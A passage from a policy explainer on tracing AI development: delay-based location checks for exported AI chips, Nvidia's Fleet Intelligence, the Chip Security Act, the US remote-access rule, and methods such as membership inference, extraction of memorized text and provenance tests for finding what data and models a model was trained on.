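If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the number, the one-way time is 5 milliseconds. Light in fiber covers about 200 kilometers a millisecond, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers if the signal traveled by fiber. Light in a vacuum covers 300 kilometers a millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers. The larger limit is safer because radio and satellite links can be faster than fiber, but no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum.

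Suppose a chip that is meant to be in Malaysia is really in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometers from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. A signal would take about 25 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip can't pass a test that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds. The chip's holder can delay the reply, but that only widens the area where the chip could be. At fiber speed, a reply after 100 milliseconds means the chip could be anywhere within 10,000 kilometers, which includes both cities. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a suspiciously large area can itself be a warning of tampering.

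A slow reply is weak evidence of diversion, because a chip that hasn't been moved also replies slowly over a poor connection. Data rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometers apart, traveled 11,050 kilometers through Stockholm and Munich. IAPS experimented with real response times and concluded that if the check assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, nearby chips would often reply too slowly to confirm their location, perhaps in more than half of cases.

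Repeating the test helps. A later proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would have each landmark send about 20 messages and use the fastest reply. It would flag a chip only if the suspicious readings continued for hours or days. The landmarks would also time messages to one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region.

IAPS estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method and the number of landmarks nearby. That is often enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It may not be enough near a border, such as between Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, which are about 100 kilometers apart.

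### What the check assumes

The method depends on the secret key staying inside one chip. If someone copied the key, another device in a permitted country could answer in the chip's place. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents describe the key as part of the chip, where it is tiny and hard to remove. An attacker would need highly specialized tools, but some governments could afford them.

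The chip must also be switched on and connected for the check to work. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggling typically happens in transit, when a chip can't respond. The check is therefore unlikely to catch a shipment on its way to China. It can show that a chip never responded from its intended data center, which gives investigators a reason to visit. But a chip that doesn't respond may instead be broken, in storage or on a closed network.

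IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting existing cloud servers, as a demonstration with Nvidia H100s did, could reduce this. The highest annual estimate is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

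### Inspections, video and sworn statements

Officials and exporters can already check on chips in simpler ways, such as visiting the data center, asking for a video tour or having the buyer sign a statement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares site visits, video and delay-based checks. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, examined a wider set of methods in September 2026.

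| Method | Cost | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Low for each chip once the landmarks are running | Any connected chip, as often as needed, but not during shipping or storage | A quick signed reply is strong evidence, but a slow one is ambiguous |
| Site inspection | High, because it takes staff and travel | A few sites at a time | High if inspectors test the chips and arrive without warning |
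| Video inspection | Lower than a visit | More sites than visits can cover | Operators can stage the scene or use AI to fake the video |
| Sworn statement | Lowest | Potentially every buyer | Depends on the signer's honesty, though prosecutors may be able to use a false statement |

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged the methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether an outsider could verify the result. CSET preferred a central system of delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. It found that as the number of chips grows, this would cost less than relying on inspections.

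CSET was also more cautious than many supporters of location checks. It expected the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warned that their "significant shortcomings" had received too little attention. It recommended that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wanted a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales. Without that record, a signed reply could show where a chip was but not whether it was allowed to be there.

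The replicas in the Supermicro case show why inspections and electronic checks work better together. A replica might fool a visitor, but it has no secret key, so it could not have signed a landmark's message. Avellar recommends using delay-based checks first and sending inspectors or requesting video when something looks wrong.

This division of labor would also suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, which Avellar describes as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doesn't think that would be enough. Exporters or independent auditors could do much of the checking, though the bureau has no system for accrediting auditors.

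### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free, optional service for companies that run its data center chips. An operator installs a small program that sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, including power use, temperature, performance, health and configuration, according to daily.dev. Operators use the service to find faulty chips, and it can also show which country a chip is in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

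The service can also obtain an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from the chip about its identity and built-in software. Nvidia compares this with a record of the approved software to check whether anyone has altered the chip's software. The service monitors the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but according to Nvidia, attestation is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Operators can therefore monitor the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, but can't get attestations for them through the service. The H100 demonstration suggests that this limit comes from Nvidia's service rather than the chips, since the H100s could sign replies to a landmark.

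On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the aim is to verify which chips they have and where those chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit this information. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for refusing.

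Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* objects that Nvidia gave no total, so nobody can calculate the share it covers. But Epoch AI's estimates show that it must be a small share of all chips sold. Google and Meta together owned Nvidia chips equal to about 3.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if every chip were as fast as a GB200, which is rated at about 2.5 H100s, these two American companies would have owned more than 1.2 million. The 100,000 monitored chips would be about 8% of that, and Nvidia has sold many more since.

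The number of monitored chips in countries with a high risk of diversion matters more for countering smuggling than the share of chips monitored worldwide. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. The new requirement could add many foreign chips to the system, but it applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a buyer that says it wants servers for its own use.

### The Chip Security Act

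Congress is considering a bill that would require checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version within days. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows other methods besides tracking chips, though news reports often describe the bill as a tracking requirement.

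*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether a chip had been illegally diverted. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also mentions "legal attestations", which are statements by companies rather than signed messages from chips.

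The law's value for tracing would depend heavily on which of these methods companies used, and readers of the bill disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says companies could choose the most suitable one. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department.

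The department would also have to write a reporting rule within a year. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair it before they had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. If IAPS is right that chips often respond too slowly even when they have not been diverted, the length of that period would determine how many false alarms reach the bureau. The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to require ten more employees and cost the bureau $12 million through 2031.

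Rehman criticizes the bill for being too weak and too slow. "Periodic" audits need not be random, and an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The committee's version would give the department twice the original bill's 180 days to require the first mechanisms. Stronger mechanisms, which the department would first have to study, might not become compulsory until four years after the law took effect.

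The committee approved the bill on March 26, but accounts of the vote conflict. The congressional record copied in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* gives a vote of 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. After the vote, the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defense bill.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the defense bill. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, and Eastland's sources said that negotiators had made few changes to the chip measures. Eastland says the final version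 of the act requires either location tracking or a way to monitor inventories.

### The arguments over tracking chips

Supporters argue mainly that the government can't enforce export controls if it doesn't know where chips go after the first sale. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's study, told Marketplace (2025) that trackers could deter smugglers. The bill's 2025 text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), adds that if the US could detect smuggling, it might allow more countries to buy chips in larger quantities with less paperwork.

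The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it and other industry groups sent a letter in which they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry groups also objected that many data centers are not connected to outside networks.

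*The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answers these objections. Sites without outside connections could use audits instead. Prototypes already work on H100s, and Nvidia has said that location software is "technically feasible to develop". The group also calls the demand for proof at global scale circular, because companies can't provide it until someone deploys the system.

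Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when a reporter asked. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence because it is public and customers will have to use the tool. The decision makes the claim that location checks are "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for showing which country a cooperative customer's chips are in.

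The objection that location checks are untested is stronger. No one has shown how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms, or how well it would work against an operator trying to deceive it. The Action Fund says that delay-based checks can place a chip within about 50 miles, but that is near the optimistic end of IAPS's range. CSET's recommendation allows for this uncertainty without delaying the law. Regulators would let companies try different methods first and could impose a single one later.

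Opponents also fear that foreign customers will distrust American chips and buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace that a tracking requirement could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. Chinese authorities have already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips. But a vice president at an American company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia said the company would gladly promise to install the software if that helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

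Some of the distrust is about remote control. According to a clause quoted by the Action Fund, the bill doesn't require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions. The government could therefore find a smuggled chip but not disable it. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

A delay-based check also reveals much less about a customer's work than ordinary monitoring does. A landmark identifies a chip and measures its response time, whereas Fleet Intelligence collects power and performance data, which may show when a customer is running a large job. Privacy is therefore a better reason to limit what the software collects and who may see it than to reject location checks altogether.

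### Why location does not reveal the user

Suppose Alder Cloud, the invented company that rents H100s to Tarn, keeps some of them in Malaysia. Tarn's contract ends, and a Chinese developer starts using the machines over the internet. The chips don't move, so every landmark measures the same delay as before. An article in Tech Policy Press objects to chip tracking on similar grounds, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

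Even a complete count of Megaspeed's chips would not show what Alibaba did with the ones it rented.

To identify a user, a cloud provider has to check its customers, a practice known as "know your customer" or KYC. Avellar describes two checks for chip exporters. One uses corporate filings and other public records to find out who really owns a buyer, because a company on a US restricted list may be buying through an intermediary. The other compares the buyer's stated purpose with its actual business. A newly founded trading firm that ordered thousands of training chips would need to explain the order. Cloud providers could run similar checks on companies that rent chips.

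Ownership checks work best before a sale. Avellar notes that they can't serve as continuous monitoring, so an exporter may miss a later change of owner. They also depend on public records, and the records where a company is registered may be incomplete. A cloud provider has better evidence after the sale, because it knows which account uses which machines. But the account holder may be reselling the capacity to someone else.

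### The remote-access rule

For several years, US rules did little to make foreign cloud providers ask who was using their chips. An October 2023 rule barred exporting chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't expressly cover renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, partly because data centers there were renting computing power to Chinese companies.

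The November 2026 rule explicitly covers data centers that supply Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. It also covers those that supply companies based in Macau or the other countries on a US list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to such a data center. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule just by not asking.

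The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, this is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. The threshold therefore equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same number. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, and a cluster like that would be well above the limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), operators must add up capacity at data centers that share computing resources or workloads. A customer that splits its rentals between unrelated providers could still stay below the limit at each.

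Under the rule, a chip exporter must ask whether the data center's customers include Chinese companies or companies they own, and must keep records of the center's own customer checks. If the data center can't or won't answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. If Alder's Malaysian data center later took on a Chinese developer above the threshold, whoever provided the access would need a license, even though the chips had arrived lawfully. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date to get a license.

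The rule may face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. Nvidia says it will implement the new rule but has asked Congress to give the rule a clear legal basis.

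Foreign data centers now have a strong reason to document who their customers are and who owns those customers, and these records are the most useful result for anyone tracing a model's compute. However, the records go to suppliers and officials, not to the public. They also focus on links to restricted countries, so a file on Tarn might show little more than that no Chinese company owns it.

Parts of the rule depend on what a customer does with the chips. The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. It does apply when remote access is used to train models that are then provided to companies from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). An operator may therefore need to know what a customer is training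 and who will receive the finished model, and neither a chip's location nor its renter's ownership records can establish that.

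## Finding out which data and models a model was trained on

Chips and customer records can show that a company had the means to train a model, but not what it trained the model on. To find that out, an investigator can test the finished model, because training data leaves traces in it. Documents are the other main evidence, and some of the most detailed have come from lawsuits.

### Testing for a single text

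A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training on a text raises the probabilities of that text's tokens, usually by a little. Membership inference uses this effect to judge whether a particular text was in the training set.

The probabilities alone are a poor guide, because a model can easily predict a routine legal notice it never trained on. Better tests subtract a baseline:

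Membership score = average log-probability under the tested model − average log-probability under a reference model

Ideally, the reference is the same model trained without the text. The investigator sets a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as training data. The false positive rate is the share of texts not used in training that score above it.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) measured how well this works with a nearly ideal reference. The researchers repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The reference was the institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

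In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared only once. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of these pairs, but the difference in the probability of each token averaged only about 2%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score that allowed for noise in each document identified 8.8%, and tests without a reference model identified at most 1.6%.

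These rates are too low for screening a large archive. Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 documents, and the developer trained on 200 of them. At the 3.8% rate, the test would find about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag almost 1,000 others.

Some texts are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Detection improved with repetition, reaching 79% for papers that the researchers inserted eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

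The traces also fade. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models can forget text they don't encounter again. The extra training that turned the model into a chatbot weakened the traces much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

Training more reference models doesn't solve the problem. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Under usual training conditions, their test scored a training text above an unused one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can't afford to train even one reference copy of a frontier model.

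### Why a positive test may not be proof

Near-copies are a common cause of false positives. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, collected 200 news articles that had appeared in slightly different versions on several sites. They set a test to a false positive rate of 1%, then applied it to models trained on other versions of an article but not on the article itself. The test wrongly labeled the article as training data 99.7% of the time. For articles without near-copies, the error rate stayed at 1–2%.

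Removing duplicates before training didn't fix this. Versions that were less than 80% similar escaped the filter and still caused false positives more than 90% of the time in a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate. Paraphrases that shared few words with the original caused far fewer. Rezaei and Liu had already warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that an accused company could discredit an auditor by demonstrating such errors.

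An investigator can't use the test to find out which website supplied an article, though an author may care little which version the developer copied.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more general objection. To prove that a developer trained a model on a text, an accuser must show that the same result would be unlikely if the developer had left the text out. That requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the text, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't retrain the model.

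Accusers can try to estimate how well a model would predict a text it wasn't trained on by testing it on texts the developer can't have used, such as articles published after training. But newer articles cover different events, so a model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Comparing a published text with an unpublished draft is also unreliable, because the model may have learned about the published version from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random over "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still find the published version more predictable, because Wikipedia discusses Harry Potter at length. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a book is weak evidence that the developer trained on the book itself.

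Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead. An owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in a text before publishing it. If the string was chosen at random from 1,000 equally likely candidates, a model that wasn't trained on the text has at most a 1% chance of ranking it in the top ten. An owner can also watermark a text by slightly favoring certain words. Both must be done before publication, so they can't help with older books. The third method is to get the model to reproduce a long passage.

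Banaei and colleagues partly answer this objection for open models. They also tried a reference model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and it kept 92% of the original reference's advantage over chance. An outsider with the full recipe could therefore build a useful reference model. The objection still holds for a closed frontier model, whose data mixture is secret.

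### Testing for a collection

Dataset inference, described for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), combines weak evidence from many texts. An owner gives an arbiter a suspect collection and a similar collection that the developer can't have seen. The arbiter runs several membership tests on both and uses part of the results to decide how much weight to give each test. A statistical test on the remaining texts then shows whether the suspect collection scores higher than chance would explain.

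The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows how much easier detecting a collection of texts is than detecting a single text. The table gives the share of single documents caught at a 1% false positive rate, with a separate threshold for each source, and the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a collection.

| Reference model | Single documents caught | Pairs needed for a collection |
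|---|---|---|
| Same data and order, without the insertions | 16.5% | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 8.2% | 14 |
| Published model from before the final stage | 2.8% | 87 |

These numbers depend on how closely the two collections match. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that the model had not trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. This happened because the model had trained on other papers, which improved its predictions for papers in general.

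Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the comparison data comes from the same author. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided a blogger's posts into groups. They trained a model on one group, then used dataset inference to test whether it had trained on a second, with a third for comparison. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that it had. Each post had its own subject and vocabulary, so the two unused groups still differed slightly. The researchers warn that a dishonest data owner could exploit this by choosing an unsuitable comparison set.

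One proposed method tests whether a model was trained on a given collection of texts by comparing them with synthetic texts, written by a second model trained to imitate the collection. One classifier tries to tell the real texts from the synthetic ones by wording alone. Another also uses membership scores, which estimate how likely it is that the tested model was trained on each text. If the scores improve the classification, the method counts that as evidence that the model was trained on the collection.

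*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compared both methods with CoDeC, which measures whether showing a model one text from a collection helps it predict another. One set of tests used 2,000 documents from each of several parts of the Pile (a public training dataset) and four sizes of a model trained on it.

| Method | Training collections detected (of 16) | Unused collections cleared (of 16) |
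|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real comparison texts | 12 | 16 |
| Dataset inference with synthetic comparison texts | 0 | 12 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 0 |

CoDeC flagged everything, and the synthetic method had too little text to learn from. In all, Zarzecki and colleagues tested 25 models, and only 201 of their 335 results were correct. They conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of training data.

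### Recovering memorized text

A model sometimes memorizes a passage well enough to reproduce it. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original words. A long match is stronger evidence than a membership score because it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 90%, it would produce a particular 50-token continuation only about 0.5% of the time.

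In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

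The results varied greatly between books. At a stricter threshold of 1%, passages extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Meta had trained the model on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both books. So failing to extract a book is poor evidence that the developer didn't train on it.

To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same test on books published after Llama's training and on Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Only copyright notices and widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, passed. Phi 4 had probably learned these from other sources, so a model can reproduce part of a book without its developer having had a copy of it.

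Shorter matches are less reliable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. The model correctly continued 7.5% of the passages in its training data for ten tokens, but also about 1.8% of similar passages that weren't in it. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore good prediction. The researchers recommend setting the threshold with matched texts from outside the training data, so that investigators know the false positive rate in advance.

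A prompt can also reveal the answer, leading a model to output text it was never trained on. The same researchers used a method that searches for a prompt to produce a chosen sentence, and got Llama 2 13B to output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

This dispute has reached the courts. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a paper that some current and prospective plaintiffs want to cite. That paper reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after additional training on other books. But it counted matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also prompted the models with detailed summaries, pooled 100 attempts for each excerpt, and did not test books the models had never seen. Cooper, who has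 helped develop competing measures, accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering large portions of copyrighted books from four of them.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

The simplest evidence that one model came from another is in the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even on the same data. A model that starts from another's weights usually stays recognizably close to them. Someone trying to hide the connection can reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, so a good test must match units regardless of their order.

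In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested all 210 pairs of 21 open models for a shared origin and correctly identified every pair that had one. Their null hypothesis was that the two models had started from separate random weights, and they could calculate the false positive rate without knowing either model's training data.

These tests need both sets of weights, which developers of closed models don't release. The alternative is to compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same prompts and measured how often they chose the same next token. They suspected a relationship when a model agreed with its possible parent significantly more often than with unrelated models. Among more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships they suspected were real, and they found 80–90%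 of those that existed. The largest models had only 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Many open models have a declared parent but no explanation of how the new version was made. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 models on Hugging Face and found that uploaders had left more than half of the fields for license and method of reuse empty. The paper's program predicts the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which increased the number of traceable chains of reuse from 31,795 to 131,788. The program can't identify a parent that an uploader has deliberately hidden, because it doesn't compare weights or outputs.

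### Accusations of distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. If the new model starts from its own random weights, comparing the two models' weights won't reveal the distillation. Similar answers don't prove it either, because the web contains a lot of text from popular chatbots and a developer may unintentionally include some of it in the training data.

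Public accusations have therefore relied mostly on account records. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs in this way, which OpenAI's terms forbid, but it didn't publish the evidence. That September, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek said that the data for the underlying V3 model came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such data on purpose.

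In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. It attributed the accounts to the three companies based on internet addresses, payment and request data, and information from other companies.

Account records like these can show who collected a model's answers, if the attribution is right. To establish which answers a company then used for training, an investigator would need the accused company's own training records.

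### Checking a training record against the weights

A developer could prove what it trained on by letting someone check its records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to do this, called proof of training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites that paper and includes the origin of training data in its list of what outsiders could verify now or soon.

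The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that will set the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
3. Afterward, it gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints.
4. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights.
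5. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that the developer claims to have just used.

The last step relies on the fading that makes finished models hard to test. When Banaei and colleagues compared checkpoints, a document's average score stayed flat until they inserted the document, then jumped and gradually declined. A verifier with checkpoints can look for that jump, while an outsider with only the finished model can measure only what remains of the increase.

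Repeating a whole training run would double its computing cost, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, divides its run into 100 intervals and falsifies the record for ten of them. A verifier who repeats 20 randomly chosen intervals has about a 90% chance of including at least one falsified interval, at a fifth of the original cost. If Tarn falsified only one interval, the chance would be 20%. For a frontier model, even a fifth of the cost could be many millions of dollars.

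The comparison also has to allow small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. A developer might hide a small amount of undisclosed data within that allowance. Another problem is that the verifier has to see the data and weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that secure features in recent chips could let two parties run agreed code without revealing their private files, but doubts that this would stop every government.

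Even a perfect check would confirm only which files went into training, not whether the developer bought each one, copied it from a website or generated it with a rival's model.

### What lawsuits, licenses and audits reveal

Discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, has revealed data sources that developers had not disclosed voluntarily. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors that Anthropic later settled, Judge William Alsup described the company's library in a June 2025 ruling. Anthropic had downloaded Books3, with about 196,640 books, then at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books and scanned them.

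According to the ruling, Anthropic selected parts of its library for training and kept some books it had decided not to use, so a list of what a developer downloaded doesn't establish what it trained on.

*Kadrey v. Meta* produced similar evidence. Court records showed that Meta had discussed licenses with publishers before downloading books from the pirate collections Library Genesis and Anna's Archive. Meta won the case in June 2025, when the judge ruled that its training was fair use on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented. Researchers could barely extract *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff Richard Kadrey, from Llama, so documents could establish what tests on the model would probably have missed.

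Licensing contracts are usually confidential, but financial filings reveal some details. Reddit's prospectus of February 2024 disclosed data licenses worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years, but did not break down the total by customer. Reddit's users, rather than the company itself, had written the posts it licensed.

Authors may know even less about the buyer. In November 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years. The publisher didn't name the company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft.

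Anyone can inspect the records for public datasets, but those records are often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources in an audit first published in 2023. Popular hosting sites listed no license for more than 70% of the datasets, and their error rate for licenses was above 50%. A developer that relied on these labels might use a dataset that its creator had restricted to research.

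The group's 2024 audit examined 14,000 websites that supply common training datasets. In a single year, new restrictions on crawlers spread to at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and to at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. An investigator therefore needs to know when a developer collected a page, because the site's current rules may not have applied then.

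### Following one article to a model

Suppose a freelance reporter sells an article about a flood to a news agency. The agency sends it to 40 newspapers, which change the headline, cut a paragraph or two and publish the article on their websites. Common Crawl copies the pages. A university team filters the crawl, removes near-duplicates and keeps one newspaper's version. Another group adds the result to a larger dataset and uploads it to a hosting site, where Tarn downloads it.

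| Who holds the article | Source shown in its records |
|---|---|
| News agency | The reporter |
| Newspaper | The news agency |
| Common Crawl | The newspaper's web address |
| University team | Common Crawl, and the web address if the team kept it |
| Makers of the larger dataset | The university team |
| Tarn | The larger dataset and the site that hosts it |

Tarn could truthfully name the larger dataset as its source without knowing who the reporter was. If Tarn followed Sherman's advice to "know your supplier", it would trace the data back only one step, and it would have to ask again at each earlier step.

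Starting from the model would be harder. A membership test might give a positive result for all 40 versions, including the 39 that the university team removed. If the reporter got Tarn's model to reproduce a long passage, that would be good evidence that Tarn had trained on some version of the article, but that version could have come from any of the newspapers. The web address could show which one, if everyone who handled the dataset after Common Crawl had kept it.

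## Bills of materials and signed records

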